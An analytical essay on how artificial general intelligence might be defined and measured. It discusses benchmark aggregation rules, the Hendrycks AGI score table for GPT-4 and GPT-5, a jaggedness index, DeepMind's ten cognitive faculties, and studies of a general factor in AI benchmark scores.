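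Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a similar point in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, citing an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two groups often reached the same verdicts but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin, the people tended to hold back, while the models tended to be confident. The paper concludes that benchmark scores can't establish general intelligence, which it says has always meant flexible competence in new situations. One of its supporting arguments is out of date. It discounted AI proofs of open mathematical problems partly because some of those problems had stayed open through obscurity. That objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved with Claude's help.

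### Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think that an uneven system can be generally intelligent, but they argue for this by criticizing the usual way of comparing intelligences. The linear model, as they call it, places every intelligent being on one scale from less to more intelligent. Narrow AI is below humans on this scale, AGI is roughly level with them, and superintelligence is above them. Even a graph of an intelligence explosion relies on this model, because its vertical axis has to show a single quantity.

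They first object that the human level on the scale keeps shifting. For example, chess counted as a pinnacle of intellect until computers mastered it. This is their weakest objection. People learned that chess was a poor test of general intelligence when chess programs turned out to be useless at everything else, and it was reasonable to drop the test for that reason.

The charge of vagueness is more serious. To calculate how a system compares with humans overall, someone has to divide thinking into types of task, decide how much each type matters, score the system on each one and combine the scores, perhaps with a penalty for severe weaknesses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a "Model X" that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56 by this method. They say there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer.

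They also call it "arguably unprincipled" to use humans as the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence although they are bad at spelling, so the standard could be apes instead. Humans find language easy and abstract logic hard, have very limited working memories and soon lose skills they don't practise, so a scale based on human abilities gives high scores for whatever our species happens to do well.

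These problems would matter less if all the scores depended on one real quantity. Thermometers made of different materials and marked in different units still rank two rooms the same way, because they all respond to temperature. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that intelligence is like this. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who thought that people have a number of more specific abilities and no all-purpose one. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes a lot of intelligence, but it isn't obvious that this ability and skill at verbal puzzles are amounts of the same thing. Researchers can partly test whether there is a single quantity by measuring whether scores on different tasks rise and fall together.

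They replace the scale with a definition of intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. General intelligence then comes in degrees along a huge number of dimensions, with no neutral way to add them up. The choice of environment can also be unfair. For example, a language model on a server in the desert with no power can't achieve anything, just as a person at the bottom of the sea can't.

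Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar to the extent that it resembles ours in what it does or how it does it, and strange to the extent that it doesn't. One of their examples is image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Some critics took this as proof that classifiers don't grasp the categories they use. But in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the classifiers were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. Optical illusions fool humans in ways that might look just as ridiculous to a machine, but nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence.

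A bizarre mistake on one task, or on a small range of tasks, doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and by the same reasoning a high IQ score doesn't show that it has a humanlike range of abilities. Both conclusions are sound, but they are only about single tests and small groups of tests. If generality is a matter of range, every failure reduces it a little, and enough failures of enough different kinds would be evidence that the system isn't generally intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't say how many that would take, and it's hard to see how they could, given their view of scales.

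### Mitchell, Todd and Toner

Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist who wrote the Yale Review essay, doubts that high scores always reflect the abilities they seem to reflect. In a Quanta Magazine interview, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she distinguishes performance from competence. A student who has memorised a textbook solution can perform well on that problem but fail a slightly different version. Similarly, one AI system was good at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers, but a control experiment found that it could still answer without the diagrams because the wording of the questions was somehow linked to the right answers. A capability profile would have wrongly credited this system with the ability to read diagrams.

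The problem affects any argument from breadth, because counting the peaks on a profile can't show how broad a system is if some of them have the wrong names. Mitchell also thinks the models' odd errors show that any internal model they have of the world isn't like ours. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could agree, since that is close to what they mean by strange. But Mitchell is much warier of drawing conclusions from success in one field. She asks whether other fields will follow if AI takes over pure mathematics, or whether it will be like Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which didn't necessarily lead to success in other fields. The comparison is imperfect because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the models that do mathematics also write essays and code. Mitchell herself says it is hard to know what transfer between fields means when a model has trained on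 nearly everything.

Benjamin Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that we don't. He wrote it in 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was current, and listed things that AI still did worse than almost all humans. It couldn't manage projects lasting more than a couple of days, often failed at simple web navigation, coped badly with people who tried to cheat it and didn't learn from experience for longer than about a week. Parts of any such list go out of date within months, but his argument still works as long as something important remains on it.

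Todd answers the charge that the human standard is unprincipled by arguing that the human level is roughly where AI stops needing people to fill the gaps. In his view, AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes its users more productive. AI that could do almost everything people do would be more like a new supply of workers, or even a new species, and it could speed up research and economic growth enormously. Todd thinks it is "rhetorically deflationary" to announce that AGI is here, since listeners will notice that life hasn't changed much and may stop expecting it to. He also rejects the idea that the raw intelligence already exists and only needs the right software around it. Some of the gaps look to him like missing skills, and he argues that AGI hasn't been built if the software it needs hasn't been.

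Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, would rather stop using the term AGI, which she calls a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time, and their differences wouldn't have mattered. With jagged progress, it can meet some definitions long before others. One person can then say that AGI arrived in 2025 and another that it is ten years away, even if they agree on what each system can do.

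Toner objects on practical grounds, without necessarily siding with Todd. She thinks the original ChatGPT was already general in a meaningful way in 2022. She wants people to name the milestone they have in mind, such as AI that does all AI research by itself or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. She still recommended "superintelligence" for systems far beyond today's, because nothing close to it existed. That advice no longer works well now that the White House also uses the word for existing software.

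### How the rule for combining scores changes the verdict

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Model X and Model Y are easy to build. Take an invented system that scores at the 99.9th percentile of human adults in mathematics, the 99th in coding, the 99th in knowledge of facts, the 20th in visual counting and the 10th in learning on the job. Suppose it counts as general if it does better than the median person, who is at the 50th percentile. Its best score passes and its worst score fails. Its mean passes too:

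(99.9 + 99 + 99 + 20 + 10) / 5 = 65.6

It also beats the median person on a majority of the entries, three out of five.

A different test-maker might split mathematics into ten entries, such as algebra, geometry and probability, and another might do the same with visual counting, using entries such as mugs and tangled loops. Assume the system scores the same on each part as it did on the whole.

| Rule | Five entries | Mathematics split into ten | Visual counting split into ten |
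|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mean | 66 | 88 | 36 |
| Maximum | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Entries above the median person | 3 of 5 | 12 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The system is the same in every column, but the mean and the majority rule both give different results across the columns. The maximum gives the same result throughout, but it is useless as a test because a pocket calculator would pass if arithmetic were on the list.

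The kind of average matters as well. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, points out that an ordinary mean lets strengths make up for severe weaknesses. He uses a family of means in which a number p controls how far this can happen:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As p falls, low scores count for more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the scores' product. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the minimum. For the original five entries, the invented system has an ordinary mean of 66, a geometric mean of 46, a harmonic mean of 28 and a minimum of 10. It therefore passes by the ordinary mean and fails by the geometric mean, although the list and the weights are the same.

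Fourati applied the formula to GPT-5's scores on the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test, where 100% is the level of a well-educated adult. The ordinary mean is 58%, the geometric mean 16% and the harmonic mean 0%. His preferred measure, which averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, is 24%. GPT-5 scored zero at storing long-term memories, which strictly makes its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces that score with a tiny positive number. Some of the results depend on the number he chose. If it had been a thousand times larger, the geometric mean would have roughly doubled.

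### Which thresholds survive

Some thresholds are less arbitrary than others. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way of averaging results that ignores duplicated tasks. The method uses a game in which one player chooses a mix of AI systems and an opponent chooses the mix of tasks that is hardest for them. The weights come from the game's equilibrium, where neither player can do better by switching to another mix. A copied task gives the opponent no new option, so ten identical mathematics entries would share the weight of one. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to results from 54 Atari video games, on which programs had seemed to be better than humans, the human player tied with the best programs.

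*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out a drawback of this method. A rule that ignores copies gives users no way to make one task count for more than another. Real branches of mathematics are also not exact copies of one another, so someone still has to decide what to list.

The effect of the weights is limited too, because a weighted mean always lies between the lowest and highest scores. The weights can therefore change whether a system passes only if it beats the median person on some entries and loses on others, as a jagged system does. The invented system's three strengths average 99.3 and its two weaknesses average 15. If the weights are equal within each group, its mean passes 50 when the strengths together get more than about 42% of the weight. Anyone who uses this mean and thinks the system fails has to believe that visual counting and learning on the job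 matter more than mathematics, coding and factual knowledge put together. Some people do believe that about learning.

Some comparisons of generality are also clear without a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting at Daily Nous, similarly said that people are clearly more general than thermostats, but that some AI systems are too different from people for either to be "more general".

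A majority rule needs no weights beyond those implied by the choice of entries, but a developer can satisfy it with little effort. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculates how many tasks a model must train on to match a given rival on at least half of a list, assuming that training on a task gives the model the top score on it. If visual counting is split into ten tests, the invented system beats the median person on three of the 14 entries. Training on four of the counting tests would bring it to seven, half the list, and it could still do very badly on the other six counting tests.

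A floor requires a system to reach a certain level on every entry, so high scores can't make up for a low one. It is hard to set the floor low enough for people to pass. If the five abilities were independent, only 1 in 32 people would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be higher, but many people whom everyone considers generally intelligent would still fail. With a floor at the 5th percentile, about 77% of people would pass, again assuming independence. The invented system would pass too, since its worst score is 10. Copying an entry doesn't change who passes, but adding new abilities makes the floor harder to meet. With fifty independent abilities instead of five, only about 8% of people would pass even at the 5th percentile.

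Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that no notion of generality is independent of the tasks. The claim that a system is AGI has no definite meaning until someone states which tasks count, how often each one comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. This rules out any threshold for general intelligence as such, whether an average or a minimum, but not a threshold for a stated purpose. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest.

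A purpose can determine both which abilities are required and at what level. An employer who needs someone to learn a new routine within a month can insist on that, however good the candidate is at mathematics. If the routine is beyond a person at the 10th percentile for learning on the job, the invented system fails, however anyone divides up its other abilities. Todd's threshold is similar. He wants to know when AI could do without people, and one missing ability may prevent that if people have to supply it. Chen and colleagues want to know whether AI has the quality people attribute to each other when they call each other intelligent, and a minimum that many humans would fail is too high for that purpose. The invented system could therefore be generally intelligent by their standard and still fall short of AGI by Todd's.

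## Scoring AI abilities against human performance

To score an AI system, a tester needs a list of abilities, a test for each and a human standard for comparison. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed all three and gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a score of 27% and its successor GPT-5 a score of 57%. A score of 100% represents the level of a well-educated adult, which the paper counts as AGI.

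### Ten abilities worth ten points each

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists derived it from more than a century of research on how people's scores on different tests tend to correlate. The theory groups many narrow abilities, such as induction and associative memory, under a few broad ones. Nearly all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it to some extent. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities for AI. They left out movement and touch because they wanted to measure the mind rather than limbs or sensors.

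Each ability counts for 10% of the total because it is unclear which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, skill at reasoning about unfamiliar problems strongly predicts scores on other tests, but the same correlation may not exist in AI, so this skill gets no extra weight.

Within each ability, a model earns points in small amounts, up to a limit for each topic or skill. Science is worth up to two points. A model gets one for the top mark in American advanced school exams in physics, chemistry or biology, and another for the top mark in a second of these subjects. Mastering all three earns nothing more, because the aim is to check for appreciable knowledge of science, not of every subject. On puzzles that ask for the missing piece of a pattern, a model gets no points if it scores below the human median, one if it scores between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and two if it scores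 higher. Other points are all or nothing. To get the two points for visual reasoning, a model must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks, including one about reading clocks.

| Ability (10 points each) | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters, comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
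| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, other people's beliefs, changing rules | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and altering text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering new information in a later session | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
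| Visual processing | Recognising, generating, searching and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Simple tasks against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A third of the 30-point gain came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 didn't have in this assessment. Mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning supplied another 13 points. Three abilities didn't improve, including long-term memory storage, where both models scored zero. To earn points for memory storage, a model has to remember something in a new session, often after 48 hours' worth of other experiences and without a search tool. The tasks include recalling a phone number, retelling the plot of a short story and applying a user's preferences without a reminder. Most adults could do at least some of this, but the models had to learn the context again in each session.

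The low score for speed is less worrying. GPT-5 could read, write and calculate quickly, but it earned none of the seven points for reaction time, comparing stimuli, moving a mouse and similar tasks. Only five points are available for deduction, planning and working out what other people believe. The speed score also penalizes time spent "thinking", so a method that improves a model's reasoning could lower it.

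Counting objects in a picture has very little weight because it shares a single point with tracing mazes, finding a hidden cartoon character and similar tasks. A model that always miscounted mugs would lose that point and perhaps no others.

### What 57% means

Hendrycks and colleagues give totals for two models but none for a group of people, so it isn't clear how far GPT-5 is from an ordinary graduate. The standard also changes from test to test. The top mark in the school exams puts a candidate at roughly the 80th percentile or better among those who sit them. Full marks require the 90th percentile on the pattern puzzles, but only the performance of an average well-educated adult on the speed tests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not just someone with a college degree, and such a person must be rare.

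For this reason, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) seems too generous when it praises the definition for specifying its comparison group precisely. It makes a better point when it notes that the definition leaves open whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted. A system might pass every test on request and still be unable to run a project by itself.

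The assessment is a list of tasks rather than a fixed dataset, so anyone can grade a model by hand using the best tests available. This makes it harder for a developer to train on the exact questions, but two careful graders could reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability as well as the total.

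In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) still used the published scores to model how AI might affect people's own reasoning. The 57% score dates from 2025, so it doesn't measure how much of the gap the leading systems of late 2026 have closed.

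Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, argue that ordinary research and engineering will be enough for most of what remains. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that AI would score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that the latest models had made him more confident. The essay's description of AI as already halfway to AGI is true only if the points are equally hard to gain. The ten missing points for memory storage may require a new way of learning, while some of the missing points for speed may need only faster software.

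### When one strength hides another weakness

A model can sometimes use a strength to get around a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and warn that it can make a system look more general than it is.

Their main example is memory. Many models can take in a very long text at once, such as all the code for a program. A developer can resupply a project's history whenever the model needs it, so the model seems to remember the project, but it is using working memory in place of long-term storage. This takes a lot of computing power, can overload the model's attention, and stops working well when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated context.

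The other example is search. GPT-5 earned none of the four points for avoiding made-up facts. To earn them, a model has to answer a set of short factual questions without tools and invent answers less than 5% of the time. One sample question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place. A model can check facts with a search engine, but this hides two weaknesses. The model can't reliably retrieve what it learned in training, and it has no lasting store of its own for private or changing information.

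People also keep notes and look things up, so it isn't obvious that a tester should ignore these aids. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* instead recommends testing the whole system with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and scores for the model alone may not reflect what users get. The paper admits that this is odd, a bit like saying that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Internet access also turns a test of historical knowledge into a test of searching. The paper's partial solution is to give the human participants the same tools.

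Tests with and without tools are both useful, but for different purposes. An employer mostly cares whether the system can do the job, with or without a workaround. Someone who wants to know whether AI has a humanlike memory needs the test without tools. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that rereading is a poor substitute for learning, the two tests should give different results on long tasks. A tester could check this by running the same job for a day, a week and a month.

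### The jaggedness index

A total doesn't show how uneven a system is. A model with five points for every ability gets 50%, and so does one with full marks for five abilities and nothing for the rest. Morris and colleagues propose a separate number for this, the jaggedness index. They start with the z-scores described earlier, capped at a limit such as 3 in either direction. The index is the standard deviation of the z-scores themselves:

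J = √(((z₁ − z̄)² + (z₂ − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)²) / N)

Here N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the mean of the z-scores. The index runs from 0 to the limit. A score of 0 means that the model has the same z-score on every task, so a system that is much worse or much better than people can still count as perfectly smooth.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had z-scores of 1.99 on the AIME mathematics competition and −1.02 on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The mean is 0.49 and each score is 1.50 away from it, so the index is 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 14.25 out of 15 on the AIME and 75% on the puzzles. Its z-scores are therefore 2.29 and 0.47, with a mean of 1.38 and an index of 0.91.

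| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Mean | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model did better on both tasks. Its performance was also more even across them, because it improved by about 1.5 standard deviations on the puzzles but only 0.3 in mathematics.

With two tasks, the index is half the gap between their scores. Morris and colleagues offer the example as an illustration and leave actual measurements to later research. The example can't show that Gemini's abilities became more even in general, since the result on a third test might have moved the other way.

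The mismatch between the two comparison groups is a bigger problem. If typical adults were the baseline for both tests, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and their indices would rise from 1.50 and 0.91 to about 2.0 and 1.3. The newer model would still be smoother, but both would look considerably more jagged.

It is also hard to know what counts as a high score. The index compares a model with the average of a group, and individual people don't match that average on everything. If scores on both tests were normally distributed and the two abilities were unrelated in people, about one person in five would have an index at least as high as Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91, and about one in thirty would reach the older model's 1.50. With a correlation of 0.5, about one in fourteen would reach 0.91. So the newer model is not especially jagged on these two tasks compared with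 individual people. A published index would be more informative if it included the range of index values for people on the same tests.

The index also treats peaks and weak spots the same way. A system that is average at four tasks and three standard deviations above average at a fifth has an index of 1.2. The index is also 1.2 if the fifth score is three standard deviations below average, although the first system has an extraordinary talent and the second a serious disability. Adding more tasks on which the system is average lowers the index in both cases. With 49 average scores and one extreme score, it is only 0.42. Anyone choosing between labels such as savant AI and narrow AI therefore needs the full profile of scores.

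### What the upper limit hides

Morris and colleagues accept that the limit on z-scores is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a level of human performance, such as the 99th or 99.9th percentile. They also mention a method based on medians, which is less sensitive to extreme results.

Any limit of this kind removes information that matters for superintelligence. In a normal distribution, about one person in 740 is at least three standard deviations above average. A system that only matched those people would get the same capped score as one far better than every human who has ever lived. By Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence has to greatly exceed people, so a tester also needs to know the size of the margin.

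The cap can even reverse a trend in the index. If a system has z-scores of 3 and −1 and its successor has 30 and 1, the index rises from 2 to 14.5 without a cap but falls from 2 to 1 with a cap of 3. The successor then seems more even, although its top score is much higher. This is awkward because Morris and colleagues want to use large changes in the index as an early warning of danger.

Removing the cap wouldn't be enough, because most tests have a maximum score. With the averages used here, a perfect AIME result gives a z-score of only 2.50, and a perfect puzzle result gives 1.57. A model that answered everything correctly would have an index of 0.47 only because the maximum z-scores differ between tests. The scoring system of Hendrycks and colleagues has the same limitation. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, so helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis couldn't have raised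 its score. That is reasonable for a scale that ends at the level of a well-educated adult, but neither method can support a claim that a system is superintelligent.

### AGI as a floor with peaks above it

Morris and colleagues think of AGI as a floor of general ability from which peaks rise. A system gets closer to AGI by raising the floor, which means improving the abilities it is worst at rather than getting even better at its strongest subject.

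This is stricter than the rule in the Levels of AGI paper, which Morris also led, because that rule lets a system fall short on a minority of tasks. The newer paper's floor applies "across all skills", so none can be below the required level. GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage would keep it from reaching a humanlike floor however well it did elsewhere, but would not necessarily disqualify it under the older rule.

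Morris and colleagues argue that systems with high peaks in the right places could transform society long before any system has a high floor. In some kinds of work, for example, AI might replace people once it was competent in every area and exceptional at the skills the work required. A peak in finding software flaws could threaten power grids or banks before anyone improved their defences. A peak in coding could speed up AI research even if the system had few original ideas, because engineering causes much of the delay in that research.

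However, they think a system with high peaks but a very low floor is unlikely to have much effect, because most projects need at least a little memory or planning. Someone who wanted to use AI in a biological attack, for example, would need it to combine reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge. A rising floor may therefore be a warning sign too, since it makes further dangerous peaks more likely and easier to use.

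Unevenness could make a system either safer or more dangerous. A system that codes brilliantly but has little common sense might pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the harm. But a system with large gaps may need people to fill them, which would make it harder for the system to carry out a complicated plan alone. Morris and colleagues suggest that, similarly, very uneven systems will tend to work alongside people, while more even ones may have little effect on jobs until they become cheap enough to replace workers quickly. The two-task example doesn't test any of these hypotheses. They do show why a forecaster should track a system's weakest and strongest abilities separately, since AI could become dangerous while still failing a strict test for AGI.

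### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a more ambitious way to build a profile. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

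DeepMind's list overlaps with that of Hendrycks and colleagues, but the differences would affect a system's score. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total, while DeepMind's researchers measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. DeepMind also treats metacognition, which includes judging how far to trust one's own answer, as a separate faculty. A model that confidently gives the wrong number of mugs may therefore have failed at both metacognition and visual counting, which is part of perception.

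In DeepMind's procedure, testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, ideally using private questions that it can't have seen in training. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of those adults the system beats in each faculty. This would fix the mismatched groups in the Gemini example, because everyone in the comparison would come from the same population. It would also give the testers a range of human profiles to compare with the system's.

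A percentage still can't show how far a system exceeds the best person in the sample. According to the paper, even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would need further study, because no practical sample can include the full range of human ability.

According to the paper, a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. If "behind" means below the median, most people would probably fail too, since few people are above the median in every faculty. The rule works better for finding weaknesses than for testing whether a person or system has general intelligence.

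It is also unclear what a weakness would mean outside the test. DeepMind's researchers expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, but they say someone still has to demonstrate such links. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes a comparison in which language models' scores on psychological tests designed for people didn't predict how the models would rank on matching practical tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. The result may not carry over to memory or reasoning, since sexism and racism are attitudes and not abilities, but it shows that a test that works well for people can be misleading when given to a machine.

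All the profiles in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* describe hypothetical systems, partly because good tests don't yet exist for many of the abilities it lists. In March 2026 Google opened a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five areas with the largest gaps in testing. It planned to announce the results on 1 June. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also calls for a large sample of people to take every test, but the prizes were only for designing the tests.

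## Whether AI test scores rise and fall together

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a single quantity underlies all of a system's abilities. If one did, systems that did well on one test would tend to do well on the others. Several research groups have found that AI test scores are strongly correlated, but these correlations are weaker evidence of general intelligence than the term "general factor" suggests.

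### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman used children's school grades to show that people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* notes that they have found it in many cultures and populations. Spearman explained it with a general factor, known as *g*.

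*Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* describes *g* as a universal finding from different sets of tests, but says that its cause is still a mystery. Every task may use the same mental capacity. Or, as Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916, each task may use many small abilities, and scores correlate because tasks share some of them.

Principal component analysis measures how far a set of scores agrees. An analyst first rescales each test so that the test-takers' average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. The first component is then the weighted sum of the tests that captures the largest possible share of the differences between test-takers. The second component captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, and there are K tests, the first component's share is:

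share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With five tests, the first component accounts for 20% of the variance in scores if the scores are unrelated, 60% if every correlation between tests is 0.5, and 100% if every correlation is 1. With only a few tests, the first component is therefore fairly large even when the tests have little in common.

### Krakauer's rise and fall of the general factor

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied this method to AI, with models as the test-takers. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, from February 2019 to December 2025. Only 42% of the possible scores were available, because the newer benchmarks didn't exist when the early models came out and developers often stop reporting the older ones.

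His main analysis therefore covers just 19 models and five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and PhD-level science. The first component accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with the 40 to 60% that Krakauer says is typical for people. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to it.

He also split the models by release date and repeated the analysis for each period, leaving out the science benchmark.

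| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer argues that in 2023 every company was using the same approach, larger models and more data, so their models improved at everything together. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in the last period. They seemed to add a second dimension that separated skill at difficult reasoning from breadth of knowledge.

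The 64% figure is very weak evidence for this because it comes from only four models and four tests, and random scores for that many would give a first component explaining roughly 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer checked his other results against randomly shuffled scores and confirmed the first component every time, but never a second one. The last period had too few models for this check. When he pooled the periods and added models one at a time, the first component stayed above 90% throughout.

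A comparison using all five benchmarks is somewhat better evidence of a decline. The share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. Either specialisation or easy tests could explain the fall. Once most models score over 90% on a benchmark, the differences between them are small and partly due to chance, which lowers the correlations.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores and correlated the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He concluded that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. Because the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, each model's remainders must add up to about zero, so a model with a positive remainder on one benchmark must have a negative one on another. Five sets of numbers that cancel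 out in this way and vary by similar amounts have an average correlation of about −0.25, so the subtraction alone would give almost exactly the average Krakauer found.

The time trend matters more. A 2025 model is better than a 2019 model at nearly everything, so scores on any two benchmarks will correlate across models released years apart, just as shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged 5 to 15. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. When Krakauer removed the trend, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, which is still higher than is typical in people.

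### Larger samples

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied a much larger sample of 591 models, all now old. The average correlation between 12 tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. That percentage isn't strictly comparable with Krakauer's because they used factor analysis, which is meant to separate what the tests share from what is specific to each.

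They suggested that the factor is stronger in AI partly because models don't get tired or distracted and can answer hundreds of questions per test. Their tests were also more alike than those in a full human intelligence test, and none measured spatial ability. For this reason, they used the term "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence". They also left open whether the models show intelligence or only "achievement", meaning learned expertise.

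In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 open models and noted that many were modified copies of a few originals. Counting each copy as a separate model makes results from such large samples look more precise than they are. Ilić and Gignac had tried to avoid this by cutting their sample down from 3,862. Hardy and colleagues also compared several possible structures and found that a general factor combined with a specific factor for each benchmark predicted unseen answers slightly better than a general factor alone.

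The most recent replication, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), uses a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. It covers 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, some of which are the same model at different settings. The first component accounts for 79% of the variation. In a factor analysis of the same scores, the main factor accounts for 74.5% of the variation common to the benchmarks, falling to 59.6% after an adjustment for release date. The size of that fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Zhu also warns that the adjustment removes real progress made by later models.

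A second test measured how well 11 of the benchmarks predict scores on the other four, which imitate paid work or tasks with many steps. A plain average of the 11 explained 77% of the variation. Using three factors raised this to 81%, but the average did better with a different family of prediction methods. A single number therefore captures most of the differences between these models, but probably not all.

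Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a smaller first component, which accounted for about half of the variation. Epoch AI used more varied benchmarks, including video, games and computer use, and had to estimate many missing scores. In a separate analysis, it found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Models that are good at mathematics therefore tend to be good at coding too.

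### Why models that are good at one test are good at others

Model size, measured by the number of adjustable weights, is one reason AI test scores rise and fall together. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in AI scores is largely a stand-in for size. But Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of only 0.54 between size and their general factor, so size can't be the whole explanation in their sample.

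Epoch AI contrasts two broader explanations for why scores on different tests rise together. In a "deep" world, a single ability controls performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

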